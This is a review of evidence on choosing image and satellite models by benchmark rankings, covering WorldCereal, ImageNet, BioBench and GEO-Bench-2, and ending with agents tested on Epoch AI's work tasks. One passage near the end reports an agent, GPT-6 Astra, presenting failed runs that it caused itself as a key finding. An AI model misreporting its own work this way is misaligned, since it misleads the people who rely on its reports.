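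### How WorldCereal chose its model

WorldCereal, which the European Space Agency funds, produces yearly maps of cropland and seasonal maps of major crops at 10-metre resolution. It also lets users make maps with their own labels and choice of crops. Butsko and colleagues chose a new model for WorldCereal using a three-step protocol that they recommend to others: set the requirements and hypotheses, decide how to adapt the model, and test it under conditions like those of its intended use.

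Most of the candidates did not meet the requirements. The new model had to accept a time series of optical, radar, weather and elevation data for each pixel, and users had to be able to retrain it without a graphics processor. Presto matched the data most closely and needed little compute to run.

Presto is a transformer, a type of neural network that learns which parts of its input to combine. Its developers pretrained it on 21.5 million pixels from around the world, without labels for any particular task. They hid parts of each pixel's data for the year, such as some of the months or all the radar data, and trained the model to fill them in. To do this well, the model has to learn regularities such as how vegetation changes over a season, which should also help it identify crops. Presto's encoder, the part that users keep after pretraining, has about 400,000 parameters (adjustable numbers),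 while SatMAE has about 300 million.

Butsko and colleagues expected Presto to beat models trained only on labelled data, and to beat them in new places and years too. They also expected an extra round of pretraining on WorldCereal's own data to help, because WorldCereal corrects its images for the effect of the atmosphere and Presto's original pretraining images lacked this correction. They therefore fine-tuned Presto both with and without the extra round.

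The tests used about 1.3 million labelled points from 176 countries, although 40% of the points came from the United States, Spain and Belgium. The points were split in three ways. The first test set was a random fifth of the data, the second came from six countries left out of training, and the third held all the points from 2021, the latest year.

The two main models compared with Presto both used CatBoost, a method that builds many decision trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of those before it. The first, WorldCereal's deployed model, used features designed by experts and was trained separately for each continent. The second, plain CatBoost, used the time series directly. A third model had Presto's design but no pretraining. The table gives F1 for cropland.

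| Model | Random split | Held-out countries | Held-out year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed model | 0.856 | 0.810 | 0.830 |
| Plain CatBoost | 0.828 | 0.777 | 0.874 |
| Presto without pretraining | 0.810 | 0.705 | 0.806 |
| Fine-tuned Presto | 0.861 | 0.829 | 0.886 |
| Fine-tuned Presto with extra pretraining | 0.861 | 0.826 | 0.884 |

The deployed CatBoost model leads plain CatBoost by 0.028 on the random split but trails it by 0.044 on the held-out year, 2021. A team choosing between them based on the random split would have picked the worse one for 2021. The two models differ in their features, time steps and training by continent, so we can't tell from the table which of these caused the reversal. Plain CatBoost and fine-tuned Presto both score higher on 2021 than on the random split, probably because the 2021 points happen to be easier, so only comparisons within a column are safe.

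Which model does better also varies by held-out country, which the average doesn't show. The deployed model beats plain CatBoost in Ethiopia, Nigeria and Tanzania, with the largest gap in Nigeria (0.857 to 0.705). Plain CatBoost wins in Argentina, Latvia and Spain, with the largest gap in Argentina (0.896 to 0.745). Perhaps the experts' features help most where the other training data are of little use, though six countries are too few to be sure. For someone mapping Nigeria, the Nigerian score is more useful than the average.

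Fine-tuned Presto leads on all three splits, and it beats both CatBoost models in every held-out country except Ethiopia, where the deployed model is ahead by 0.009. But its lead over the better CatBoost model is only 0.005 on the random split, 0.019 on the held-out countries and 0.012 on the held-out year. With one reported score per model on each split, some of that lead could be luck in training. Presto's consistency stands out more than its lead, because no other model comes close to the top on every split. Plain CatBoost nearly matches Presto on the held-out year but is 0.052 behind in the held-out countries, while the deployed model is close to Presto in the held-out countries but further behind on the held-out year.

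The gains are larger for telling crops apart, a task with only 255,000 labelled points. Fine-tuned Presto has a macro-F1 of 0.809 on the random split, against 0.728 for plain CatBoost. The scores are 0.650 and 0.563 on held-out countries, and 0.686 and 0.649 on the held-out year. Millet and sorghum, which the team treated as one class, gained the most. This class makes up a small share of the labels, and its F1 rose from 0.415 to 0.530, although the test included only about 100 such points.

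Without pretraining, the same design's score on cropland in held-out countries fell from 0.829 to 0.705. The extra round of pretraining made little difference on cropland. For crop types, it raised the score on the random split but lowered it on the other two. Butsko and colleagues concluded that their third hypothesis was wrong.

They also inspected the maps by eye, because a score from scattered points can miss faults such as blurred field boundaries or visible seams between tiles. On one American patch, the version with extra pretraining produced a much worse cropland map than ordinary fine-tuned Presto, even though both had the same F1 score on the random split.

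### Would a leaderboard have led WorldCereal astray?

The WorldCereal case is a good example of choosing a model by its requirements, but it doesn't show that benchmark leaders would have failed, because Butsko and colleagues tested only one foundation model. They defend this by arguing that a team with a deadline can't try everything and needs something that works, even if a better option exists.

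Tseng and colleagues partially checked this by testing several foundation models on time series of single pixels. They trained only a linear classifier on each model's frozen features, meaning its outputs without any further training of the model. The last column shows results for a French dataset with several crop types, and the others show results for identifying one kind of land each.

| Model | Cropland, Togo | Coffee, Brazil | Maize, Kenya | Crop types, France |
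|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presto | 75.5 | 98.8 | 84.0 | 63.0 |
| AnySat | 73.4 | 76.7 | 75.5 | 66.1 |
| Galileo-Nano | 73.5 | 76.4 | 84.5 | 67.3 |
| Galileo-Base | 74.8 | 99.3 | 84.2 | 73.0 |

AnySat needs 23 times as much computation as Presto and scores lower on three of the four datasets, so this benchmark wouldn't have led WorldCereal to choose AnySat. Galileo is the likelier missed opportunity. Galileo-Base has the best average rank on these tasks, 1.8 against Presto's 3.0, and might have beaten Presto on WorldCereal's data too. But it is much larger than Galileo-Nano, so retraining it without a graphics processor could have been too slow. Galileo-Nano needs only 2.3 times Presto's computation and may well have been fast enough, but its average rank is slightly worse than Presto's.

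A leaderboard based on single images would have been less useful for choosing a model. Tseng and colleagues also rank models on image tasks, but Presto isn't in that ranking because it works on single pixels. CROMA, the best model there outside the Galileo family, accepts only one date at a time, so it can't directly use the seasonal changes that WorldCereal relies on. On EuroSAT, a set of European satellite images, Presto's developers report 95.3% accuracy after fine-tuning, compared with 99.0% for SatMAE. Someone choosing by that score would have picked SatMAE, which has about 760 times as many parameters as Presto and was built for a different kind of input. Reading the models' input requirements would have prevented this mistake without any testing.

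It's also hard to tell which satellite models perform best. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) reviews 152 papers and finds 47 cases in which two papers' scores for what appears to be the same model and benchmark differ by at least five points, including 18 in which they differ by at least ten. Researchers attach different final layers to the same pretrained model and vary other details of the test, so part of a published lead can come from the set-up. Presto's 0.005 lead on WorldCereal's random split is tiny by comparison, although a single team ran all the models in that test on the same data.

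Much of this evidence comes from a small group of people. Hannah Kerner, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, is an author of *Mission Critical* and of the papers on Presto, Galileo and WorldCereal. The WorldCereal paper has nine authors, four of whom had helped to develop Presto. Their knowledge of the model probably helped them get good results from it, and another team might not do as well. A test by people with no stake in any of the models would be more convincing.

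### Random forests against transformers

A random forest is an obvious candidate if a model has to run on ordinary processors. Rolnick and colleagues claim that random forests often beat Vision Transformers, but the paper they cite for this tests no random forests. Other researchers have since compared the two kinds of model on satellite data.

In *From Time-series Generation, Model Selection to Transfer Learning*, Long, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models the same pixel data, which makes theirs one of the fairer comparisons. The task was classifying land as maize, soybeans or everything else at three sites in the American Midwest. A transformer was the most accurate at every site, averaging between 94.9% and 95.8%, but the random forest wasn't far behind. In the main set of repeated tests, which included both models, the best and worst combinations of model and data preparation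 were at most 4.1 points apart. The random forest also trained much faster and ran well on ordinary processors, so Long and colleagues recommend it to users with little computing power. Each site had up to 400,000 labelled pixels and only three classes, and harder tasks may produce larger differences between the models.

Hemmerling, Schwieder and colleagues (*The role of spatial context and multitask learning*, 2026) found a much larger gap in Bavaria. They used a transformer designed for satellite time series to map 23 crop types and a background class. Its versions reached 92% or 93% accuracy, and the best had a macro-F1 of 0.83. The random forest reached 80% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.54.

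Part of that gap may come from how the forest was trained. It received one pixel from well inside each field, plus some background pixels, but had to classify every pixel in the test area, including those on field edges. The transformer trained on more than 200,000 whole patches of 30 × 30 pixels. Its access to neighbouring pixels explains little of the difference, because a version limited to 2 × 2 pixels still had a macro-F1 of 0.79. The rest could come from the model or from its far larger training sample, and the experiment can't separate the two.

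Presto's developers also compared it with random forests, and which did better depended on the task. On the three crop datasets from Togo, Brazil and Kenya, the random forest had a mean F1 of 0.44, while a simple classifier on Presto's features had 0.84. For estimating how much water live vegetation holds, which matters for fire risk, the forest had the smallest error of all the models, 23.8 against 25.3 for fine-tuned Presto. For estimating the severity of algae blooms, the forest had the largest error, 1.25 against 0.82, and even a plain linear regression did better. The last two tasks each had fewer than 1,600 training examples, so a small training set doesn't reliably favour the forest.

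In most of these comparisons a transformer was more accurate than a random forest, by a few points on an easy task and by more than ten on a hard one, so the results don't support a general rule that random forests beat transformers on satellite data. They don't quite refute Rolnick and colleagues either, because the transformers were all designed or adapted for time series. The original claim was about "highly regarded computer vision approaches", which most naturally means models made for photographs. A random forest given a full year of data could easily beat a photograph model given one image, but none of these studies tested that.

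The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that simple models deserve a proper test. *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (2024) reports that well-tuned, slightly modified convolutional networks, an older type of image model, matched the best satellite foundation models. In WorldCereal, plain CatBoost came within 0.012 of Presto on the held-out year. A user who tries a tree-based model first will often lose only a little accuracy, and will at least have a score that any more expensive model must beat.

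### Paying for the computation once

A user can avoid most of the computation if someone else has already done it. A foundation model can turn a pixel's year of data into an embedding, a fixed list of numbers that summarises it. Presto's embedding has 128 numbers. If a provider computes embeddings for every pixel and publishes them, each user only has to train a small classifier on top. A linear classifier that separates cropland from other land needs 128 multiply-adds per pixel, so for the whole world it takes

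1.3 trillion × 128 / 100 billion ≈ 1,700 seconds,

or 28 minutes on the same machine that needs 16 years to run Presto itself.

Storage and transfer then become the main constraints. At one byte per number, the embeddings fill about 166 terabytes, which would take 15 days to download at one gigabit per second. It makes more sense to run the classifier on computers near the provider's copy of the data.

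Sharing the computation also weakens the case for small models. If 100 projects use the embeddings from one run of AnySat, each project's share is less than four machine-years, about a quarter of the machine time it would need to run Presto on its own. When embeddings are already available, users can choose between them mainly by accuracy.

*From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026) tests this approach in Maine with yearly embeddings from AlphaEarth, a foundation model by Google DeepMind. The researchers trained a random forest on the embeddings, using labels from the US Department of Agriculture's crop map. They compared the result with labels that two people had assigned to 385 random points from images, without seeing the maps. The forest matched these labels at 95.3% of the points, compared with 91.7% for the government map that had supplied its training labels. TerraMind, a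 foundation model that the researchers fine-tuned for the task, matched them at 93.5%. That is about seven fewer of the 385 points than the forest, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.14).

On this task, a random forest using ready-made embeddings did about as well as a fine-tuned foundation model. That is encouraging for users with limited computing power, but the human check covered only one block of one state in one year, and the researchers didn't measure the two methods' costs under equal conditions. Butsko and colleagues note that foundation models consistently do better with fine-tuning than with frozen features, and a user who has only the embeddings can't fine-tune the model that made them. The user is also limited to the years and areas the provider covers, and a yearly embedding doesn't help a ministry that needs a crop forecast before the harvest.

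Embeddings don't always beat ordinary satellite features either. *Harvesting AlphaEarth* (2026) compares the two for finding cover crops, which farmers plant to protect the soil between main crops. Random forests on ordinary features did best overall, with accuracy and weighted F1 of roughly 0.80 to 0.85. Models using AlphaEarth embeddings had a higher F1 for fields with cover crops but mislabeled more of the fields without them. An inspector looking for fields to visit might prefer the embeddings, while an agency that pays farmers according to the map would probably want fewer false positives.

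## How often rankings change: evidence from image models

WorldCereal's developers tested one foundation model on their own data, so their results can't show how often the leader of a ranking loses its place. Measuring that requires retesting many ranked models on other data. Researchers have done this most often with models ranked on ImageNet, whose standard version contains web photographs in 1,000 classes. In some of these studies the models stay in almost the same order, while in others the ImageNet order is nearly useless for predicting the new one. Much depends on how different the second test is from ImageNet and how close the models' ImageNet scores were.

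### New photographs of the same things

By 2019, researchers had compared models on the same ImageNet test pictures for years, and some leaders might have owed their rank to quirks of those pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by collecting 10,000 new pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr and repeating the original labelling procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 points, but the order hardly changed. A straight line describes the results well:

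new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

By this formula, a model that scores 80% on the old pictures scores 68.6% on the new ones, and a model that scores 70% drops to 57.5%. The better model's lead grows from 10 points to 11. If the leaders had mostly learned the quirks of the old pictures, their lead would have shrunk.

The few reversals near the top were between models that had almost tied. Among the top 16 models in the original ranking, 9 of the 120 pairs reversed, and no reversed pair had been more than 0.4 points apart. Five of the nine reversals were among the top four. The original leader dropped to third, but all four scored 72.1% or 72.2% on the new pictures, with a margin of error of about 0.9 points. Someone who had chosen the original leader would have lost less than 0.1 points of accuracy.

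Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how scores can fall while the order holds. Suppose the difficulty of the pictures follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each machine-learning model has a single skill level *s*. They show that, under a convenient assumption about how skill and difficulty combine, accuracy is

Φ((*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1)),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, skills of 1.2 and 1.0 give accuracies of 80% and 76%. If the average difficulty rises to 0.5, the accuracies fall to 69% and 64%. Accuracy always rises with skill, so harder pictures lower every score without changing the order.

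The way pictures are selected can change how difficult a test set is. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of Flickr pictures. The pictures in all three were correctly labelled, and the versions differed only in how readily people had matched the pictures to their labels. Models' average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test for the hardest version and 2.1 points higher for the easiest. For each version, models' accuracy rose roughly linearly with their accuracy on the original test.

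The assumption that each model has a single skill level is the one most likely to fail in other settings. If one model is better at close-ups and another at distant animals, their ranking can reverse when the mix of pictures changes. Such a reversal is unlikely when the new photographs come from the same website and cover the same classes.

### A different dataset, with every model retrained

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, built a dataset that differs much more from ImageNet. It also has 1,000 classes with 1,000 pictures each, but the classes are different, and a program chose the pictures by their web captions, with no human check. They trained nine well-known designs on it from scratch, ranging from AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, to recent ones such as ConvNeXt. The best accuracy was about 60%, compared with 85% on ImageNet, partly because many labels were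 wrong, but the nine designs ranked in the same order on both datasets. The leader, EfficientNet V2, had about 1.5 times AlexNet's accuracy on each.

Researchers running such an experiment know which ranking to expect and could tune each model until it reaches its expected rank. Salaudeen and Hardt guarded against this by setting the same tuning budget for every design in advance.

Their result is strong evidence that a design that works well on one large photo dataset will work well on another. It is weaker evidence about a trained model that a user downloads and runs as it is, because retraining lets every design adapt to the new data. Salaudeen and Hardt also picked designs that had each marked an advance, and the gaps between such designs are wider than the gaps between this month's leaders. The order was less secure where the gaps were small. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs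 in ten classes, most of the best models were within the margin of error of each other. When the test pictures were blurry or cropped, ConvNeXt overtook EfficientNet V2 on both ImageNet and ImageNot.

Shirali and Hardt, in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, rebuilt ImageNet from captioned web pictures and found that models trained on the original did significantly worse on the new version. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the ranking was stable there too, and conclude from this and the two earlier studies that ImageNet rankings, unlike the scores, are good enough to track progress in computer vision. Choosing a model requires a more reliable ranking, because if two nearly equal models swap places, the field has progressed just as much but a user may have picked the wrong one.

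Even for photographs, the evidence that rankings hold across datasets is somewhat mixed. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a 2019 study by Simon Kornblith and colleagues as showing near-perfect agreement between ImageNet ranks and ranks on other datasets. Salaudeen and Hardt read the same study as showing a strong correlation, but with rankings that did not replicate cleanly on some smaller, older datasets. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compares accuracy on ImageNet's original labels with accuracy on corrected ones. The two were closely related among the weaker half of the models, but less so among the stronger half. Several models agreed with the corrected labels more often than the original labels did. Among stronger models, a higher score on the original labels may therefore come partly from repeating the mistakes in those labels.

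### Six datasets from practical work

Kornblith's 2019 study used 12 datasets, all from the web. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt repeated the exercise in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023), using six datasets that people had collected for a practical purpose. They fine-tuned 19 models with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, and searched widely for the best training settings for each. The table shows their results for the models above 70%. The last column gives the expected gain, on a scale of 0 to 100, from using a model that scores ten points higher on ImageNet.

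| Dataset | Task | Measure | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Gain from 10 ImageNet points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech Camera Traps | 15 kinds of animal | Accuracy | 0.17 | 1.1 |
| APTOS 2019 | Severity of diabetic eye disease | Weighted kappa | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Human Protein Atlas | 28 kinds of protein in microscope images | Macro-F1 | 0.26 | 2.9 |
| SIIM-ISIC | Melanoma or not | Area under the ROC curve | 0.44 | 0.5 |
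| Cassava Leaf Disease | Four diseases or healthy | Accuracy | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| EuroSAT | 10 kinds of land | Accuracy | 0.05 | 0.0 |

The correlations are low for different reasons. EuroSAT is too easy to separate the models. Every model that scores above 60% on ImageNet gets at least 98.5% right on EuroSAT, so a user could choose any of them.

The eye-disease data leave more room for improvement, and here better training data helped more than a better ImageNet model. Scores are given in weighted kappa, which measures agreement with doctors' grades and penalises large errors more than small ones. The best entry in the public competition for this dataset scored 0.936. Fang and colleagues got 0.896 from ResNet-50, an older network, after adding training data, varying the images more and enlarging them. The deeper ResNet-152 got 0.890 with the same changes.

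In the cassava competition, the winner reported scores of 89.5% for EfficientNet B4, 89.4% for MobileNet (a network designed for phones), and 88.8% for a Vision Transformer. Combining models raised the score to 91.3%. A farmer's app could use MobileNet instead of EfficientNet B4 and lose only 0.1 percentage points.

In melanoma detection, ImageNet accuracy only weakly predicts a model's area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the model rates a random melanoma as more suspicious than a random harmless spot. It predicts plain accuracy on the same pictures better, but plain accuracy is a poor guide here because only 8.8% of the pictures show melanoma.

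ImageNet accuracy predicted performance better on the other two datasets. The protein result surprised Fang and colleagues because microscope images look nothing like web photographs. They suspect that larger models help when a task still has plenty of room for improvement. On the camera-trap pictures, a newer model with 85.4% accuracy on ImageNet outperformed all 19 earlier models, but it was also trained on more varied versions of the pictures. The camera-trap test used the same locations as the training data, so it can't show how the models would rank at new sites.

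The ImageNet leader can therefore still be a good choice when the correlation is weak. On four of the six datasets, the line is so flat that most good models perform about equally well. A user who picks the leader loses little accuracy but may pay for a large model when a small one would do.

Fang and colleagues found the same strong correlation as the 2019 study when they used their own set-up on CIFAR-10, so their methods don't explain the difference between the two studies. They think the difference comes from the source of the pictures, because models trained on huge amounts of web data are likely to do well on any test taken from the web. With only six datasets, this remains a conjecture. They also found that on four of the six datasets, a model's average score on the other five predicted its rank better than ImageNet accuracy did. Scores on a benchmark made of practical tasks may therefore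 help predict performance on a new practical task, even when the tasks look quite different.

### A claim of crisis

O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026), in *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, suggest that most, if not all, current measures of how well a model transfers are severely misleading outside tightly constrained uses. A test set can never contain every distance, angle, background and species that a camera trap will record, so they see no reason to expect a model's errors in deployment to resemble its errors on the test.

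One striking case is a model trained on more than 3 million camera-trap pictures from 18 American studies. It had about 97% accuracy on pictures like those it was trained on, but as little as 36% on another dataset from the same region. This result covers only one model, so it doesn't show that a different model would have done better.

Only one of the four cases clearly involves a change in ranking. In that case, a study of posture in bird flocks, the models with the best standard scores weren't the most accurate when people checked the results by hand. The two medical cases are about whether one good property predicts another, such as whether an accurate model also resists images altered to fool it. Because the four cases were chosen as examples, they can show that these failures happen but not that they are typical.

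The article's practical advice doesn't depend on the claim of crisis. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray want researchers to publish their test pictures and state the conditions under which a score should hold. They also want more online tools that let people try a model on their own labelled pictures. In the University of Exeter's *Wildlife imaging shows that AI models aren't as smart as we think*, O'Shea-Wheller says the only reliable way to evaluate a model is to test it in the specific use case. The ImageNet studies give some reason to think that a benchmark can also reliably rank models on similar photographs, but not that it can reliably predict their accuracy.

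### Counting reversed pairs in ecology

*BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) is a larger test, covering 46 models and nine ecology tasks with 3.1 million pictures of animals, plants, fungi and plankton. It keeps each model's features frozen and adds a simple classifier for each task. The score is macro-F1 for all but two tasks. Spearman's rho between ImageNet accuracy and the BioBench score is 0.55 for all 46 models (95% interval 0.45 to 0.64) and 0.42 for those above 75% on ImageNet (0.15 to 0.65). One passage of the paper instead gives 0.82 and 0.55, but the reported intervals fit the lower pair of figures.

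Stevens concludes that, among models with ImageNet accuracy above 75%, ImageNet ranks about 30% of pairs in the wrong order. Stevens calculated this figure by putting Spearman's rho into the formula for Kendall's tau, (1 − τ)/2. Tau is usually closer to zero than rho, so the true share is probably higher.

Without the individual scores, we can only estimate tau. If the two sets of scores roughly follow a joint normal distribution with ordinary correlation *r*, then

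*r* = 2 sin(πρ/6) and share reversed = 1/2 − arcsin(*r*)/π,

with angles in radians. For ρ = 0.42, *r* is 0.44 and the share is 36%. For all 46 models it is 31%, where the paper has 22%. The interval for the better models is wide, from 27% to 45%.

*Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026) reports rho, tau and the number of reversed pairs for 16 models that match pictures with text. Between two of its measures, rho is 0.41, tau is 0.35, and 39 of the 120 pairs of models change order. That is 32.5%, which matches (1 − τ)/2, while (1 − ρ)/2 would give 29%. Only 4 of the 39 reversals are clearly larger than sampling error. The others involve models that the test can't reliably separate on at least one of the two measures, and many of BioBench's reversals may be of this kind.

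A user also needs to know how much performance they lose by choosing the wrong model. BioBench lists the top model from each of 11 families, and SigLIP 2 leads them on ImageNet with 88.9%. The table compares SigLIP 2 with the best of the 11 models on each task.

| Task | SigLIP 2 | Best of the eleven |
|---|---|---|
| Individual beluga whales | 3.6 | 9.2 (V-JEPA) |
| Traits of fish | 70.7 | 75.2 (DINOv2) |
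| Fungi | 39.0 | 51.0 (BioCLIP 2) |
| Pressed plants | 65.2 | 73.1 (BioCLIP 2) |
| Animals in camera traps | 29.3 | 30.5 (DINOv2) |
| Animal behaviour from drones | 58.4 | 59.3 (SigLIP) |
| Mammal behaviour in web videos | 73.9 | 73.9 (SigLIP 2) |
| Plankton | 4.0 | 4.2 (DINOv2) |
| Plants in the wild | 47.9 | 53.8 (BioCLIP 2) |

SigLIP 2, which ranks first on ImageNet, also has the best average over the nine tasks, 43.5. But it is the best model for only one of them. Using it for every task loses about 4 points on average compared with choosing the best model for each. The loss is about a point or less on four of the tasks and 12 points on fungi. BioCLIP 2, trained on pictures of living things, is almost 9 points behind SigLIP 2 on ImageNet but far ahead on fungi and plants. It has a skill that ImageNet barely tests, which the single-skill model can't represent.

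The ranking reverses on the whale task, where V-JEPA beats SigLIP 2, but this should not matter to users. Both models are useless for the task with frozen features, whereas a specialised system has a published score of 66.5. Stevens acknowledges that testing with frozen features underestimates what fine-tuning could achieve.

### Why correlations fall among the best models

A correlation falls when the range of models narrows, even if the benchmark is as good as before. Height, for example, predicts success in basketball much better among all adults than among professional players, who are nearly all tall. A narrower range could also explain the fall in rho from 0.55 to 0.42, which Stevens takes as a sign that ImageNet stops being a good guide once models pass 75%.

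Suppose the spread of benchmark scores shrinks to a fraction *k* of what it was, while the line through the results and the scatter around it stay the same. The correlation *r* becomes

*kr* / √(1 − *r*² + *k*²*r*²).

For BioBench, *r* is about 0.57 over all models. If the spread were 30% narrower (*k* = 0.7), *r* would fall to 0.44, which corresponds to a rho of 0.42 and would explain the whole fall in rho. The 75% cut probably narrows the spread much more than that. Among the eleven family leaders, it reduces the standard deviation of ImageNet accuracy from 21 points to 3. The same caution applies to the low correlations reported by Fang and colleagues, who left out models below 70%.

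The lower correlation is still the relevant one for a user choosing only among good models. It doesn't show that the benchmark has become worse, because it was always harder to tell good models apart than to tell them from bad ones.

### Rankings within satellite mapping

ImageNet was not designed for ecology, so a benchmark built for the relevant field might do better. In *GEO-Bench-2*, Simumba, Lehmann and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 14 models on 19 satellite and aerial datasets. They ranked the models on a broad "Core" set and on eight narrower groups of datasets, such as those for classification or for multi-temporal tasks, which use images from several dates.

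The published ranks are enough to compute how well the Core ranking predicts the others. For classification, the squared differences in rank add up to 164, so

ρ = 1 − 6 × 164 / (14 × 195) = 0.64.

For multi-temporal tasks, the sum is 264 and ρ is 0.42. The table also shows the number of reversed pairs, and the results of both calculations without the two ResNet-50 models, which come last in all three rankings.

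| Core compared with | ρ, all 14 models | Pairs reversed | ρ, without the last two | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.64 | 24 of 91 (26%) | 0.43 | 24 of 66 (36%) |
| Multi-temporal | 0.42 | 31 of 91 (34%) | 0.08 | 31 of 66 (47%) |

Removing two weak models leaves the other 12 in the same order, but it reduces the correlation between the Core and multi-temporal rankings almost to zero, so the Core ranking predicts the order of those 12 on multi-temporal tasks little better than chance. The correlation across all 14 models looked respectable mainly because both rankings put the two weak models last.

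The real agreement between rankings may be even lower, because the groups share datasets. Two of the four classification datasets and three of the four multi-temporal ones also belong to the Core set, which makes the rankings more similar.

Some models' ranks change a lot between groups of tasks. Clay is first on Core and second on multi-temporal tasks, but ninth on classification. TerraMind Large is sixth on Core and first on multi-temporal tasks. A version of DINOv3 trained on satellite images is tenth on Core, but first on images with pixels smaller than 10 metres. These differences are partly understandable, because models built for ordinary photographs do well on sharp colour images, while models that use the other spectral bands have an advantage for crops and burn scars. Ranks don't show how large the differences in performance are, and Simumba and colleagues report that the ConvNeXt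 models come close to the leaders even where the extra bands matter.

Which model leads a broad average can thus depend on which datasets the average includes. Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues called this problem "the benchmark lottery" in a 2021 paper of that title. For someone who maps crops through the season, the multi-temporal ranking is more relevant than the broad average.

Rankings also depend on how testers adapt the models. When Simumba and colleagues froze the pretrained models instead of fine-tuning them, more than 20% of the pairs changed order. Using a single date in the multi-temporal tasks changed the order even more. BioBench's rankings, which are based on frozen features, could therefore mislead a user who plans to fine-tune, even if the user's pictures closely match the benchmark's.

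### When the best option isn't a foundation model

A ranking of foundation models can also leave out the best candidate. *PANGAEA* (Marsocci, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 foundation models with two networks that had no pretraining. One of the two, a UNet, is a standard convolutional network for labelling every pixel of an image. It was trained from scratch on each dataset and ranked in the top two on 6 of the 11. No foundation model did so on more than 3.

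The comparison somewhat favours the UNet, because all of it was trained on each task, while the foundation models were frozen and only a final part added to them was trained. The UNet came first on five datasets, but its lead over the best foundation model was less than one point on four of them. On the fifth, where the task was to outline small farm fields, it scored 46.3 against 27.2. Something seems to have gone wrong there, because 8 of the 12 foundation models did better with a tenth of the labels than with all of them.

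With a tenth of each dataset's labels, the UNet was in the top two on 2 of the 11 datasets, while CROMA, a foundation model trained on optical and radar images, was on 6. Pretraining helps most when labels are scarce, so a ranking made with thousands of labels can mislead a team that has a few hundred.

On one satellite benchmark, Marsocci and colleagues found no consistent gain from fine-tuning, while on the other, GEO-Bench-2, Simumba and colleagues found that it always helped. With fine-tuning, the satellite models in GEO-Bench-2 generally beat the ResNet-50s, but they did not consistently beat ConvNeXt models pretrained on ordinary photographs. In both benchmarks, a user who looked only at models built for satellite images would sometimes have missed a better one.

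### Why there is no general failure rate

In these studies, anywhere from none to almost half of the pairs reversed. Averaging these shares wouldn't give a failure rate for leaderboards, because the researchers didn't draw their tasks at random from all the work people do with image models. Fang and colleagues looked for datasets unlike web photographs, and Stevens wanted to capture what ImageNet misses. Simumba and colleagues dropped datasets on which the models did about equally well, so their results leave out jobs where almost any model would do. Salaudeen and Hardt chose landmark designs. These choices suit each study's purpose, but they affect how many pairs reverse.

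Publication bias probably skews the evidence further. A wildlife team that picks the top model has more reason to write a paper about the leaderboard if the model fails badly than if it works. The bias can be reversed when people expect failure, and ImageNot was worth publishing partly because the order held so well.

The share of reversed pairs also differs from the share of users who choose badly, because some reversals make little difference to performance. The loss was almost nothing among the top four models tested by Recht and colleagues, but 12 points for fungi in BioBench. A user therefore needs to consider the likely loss from choosing the top-ranked model as well as the correlation.

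All of these ranking studies also used another labelled dataset as the second test, usually with a standard metric. None of them checked how the models performed in deployment, such as whether a park's animal counts or a ministry's crop area estimates were right.

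## Benchmark scores and useful work: evidence from language models and agents

Some researchers have tested language models by asking people to judge finished work, such as a research report or a change to a program, rather than only scoring the models on a second labelled dataset. Many of these tests use agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Models usually do much worse in these tests than their benchmark scores suggest. There is less evidence that their ranking changes, partly because few of the tests include enough models and tasks to establish a ranking.

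### Work tasks at a research group

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tests models on work its own staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October 2026 round, in which six models each attempted 11 tasks once, without human help. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Each model had about the same background information as a new employee. Epoch graded the results by hand against a list of requirements it would also apply to an employee's work.

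The leaders, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean 65% of the work was done, because the models may have met the easier requirements. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. The report would have misled anyone who relied on it, no matter how many other requirements it met.

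Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are nearly level on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks. No pair of models changed order between the index and the tasks, but a manager at Epoch who saw the near-tie and picked the cheaper or more familiar model could have ended up with the one that scored 17 points lower.

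Luck could account for some of the gap. If the November round had 11 tasks, like October's, and the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the average difference would be 25/√11, or about 7.5 points. A 17-point lead would then be a little over two standard errors. The choice of tasks also makes the models look slightly worse. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

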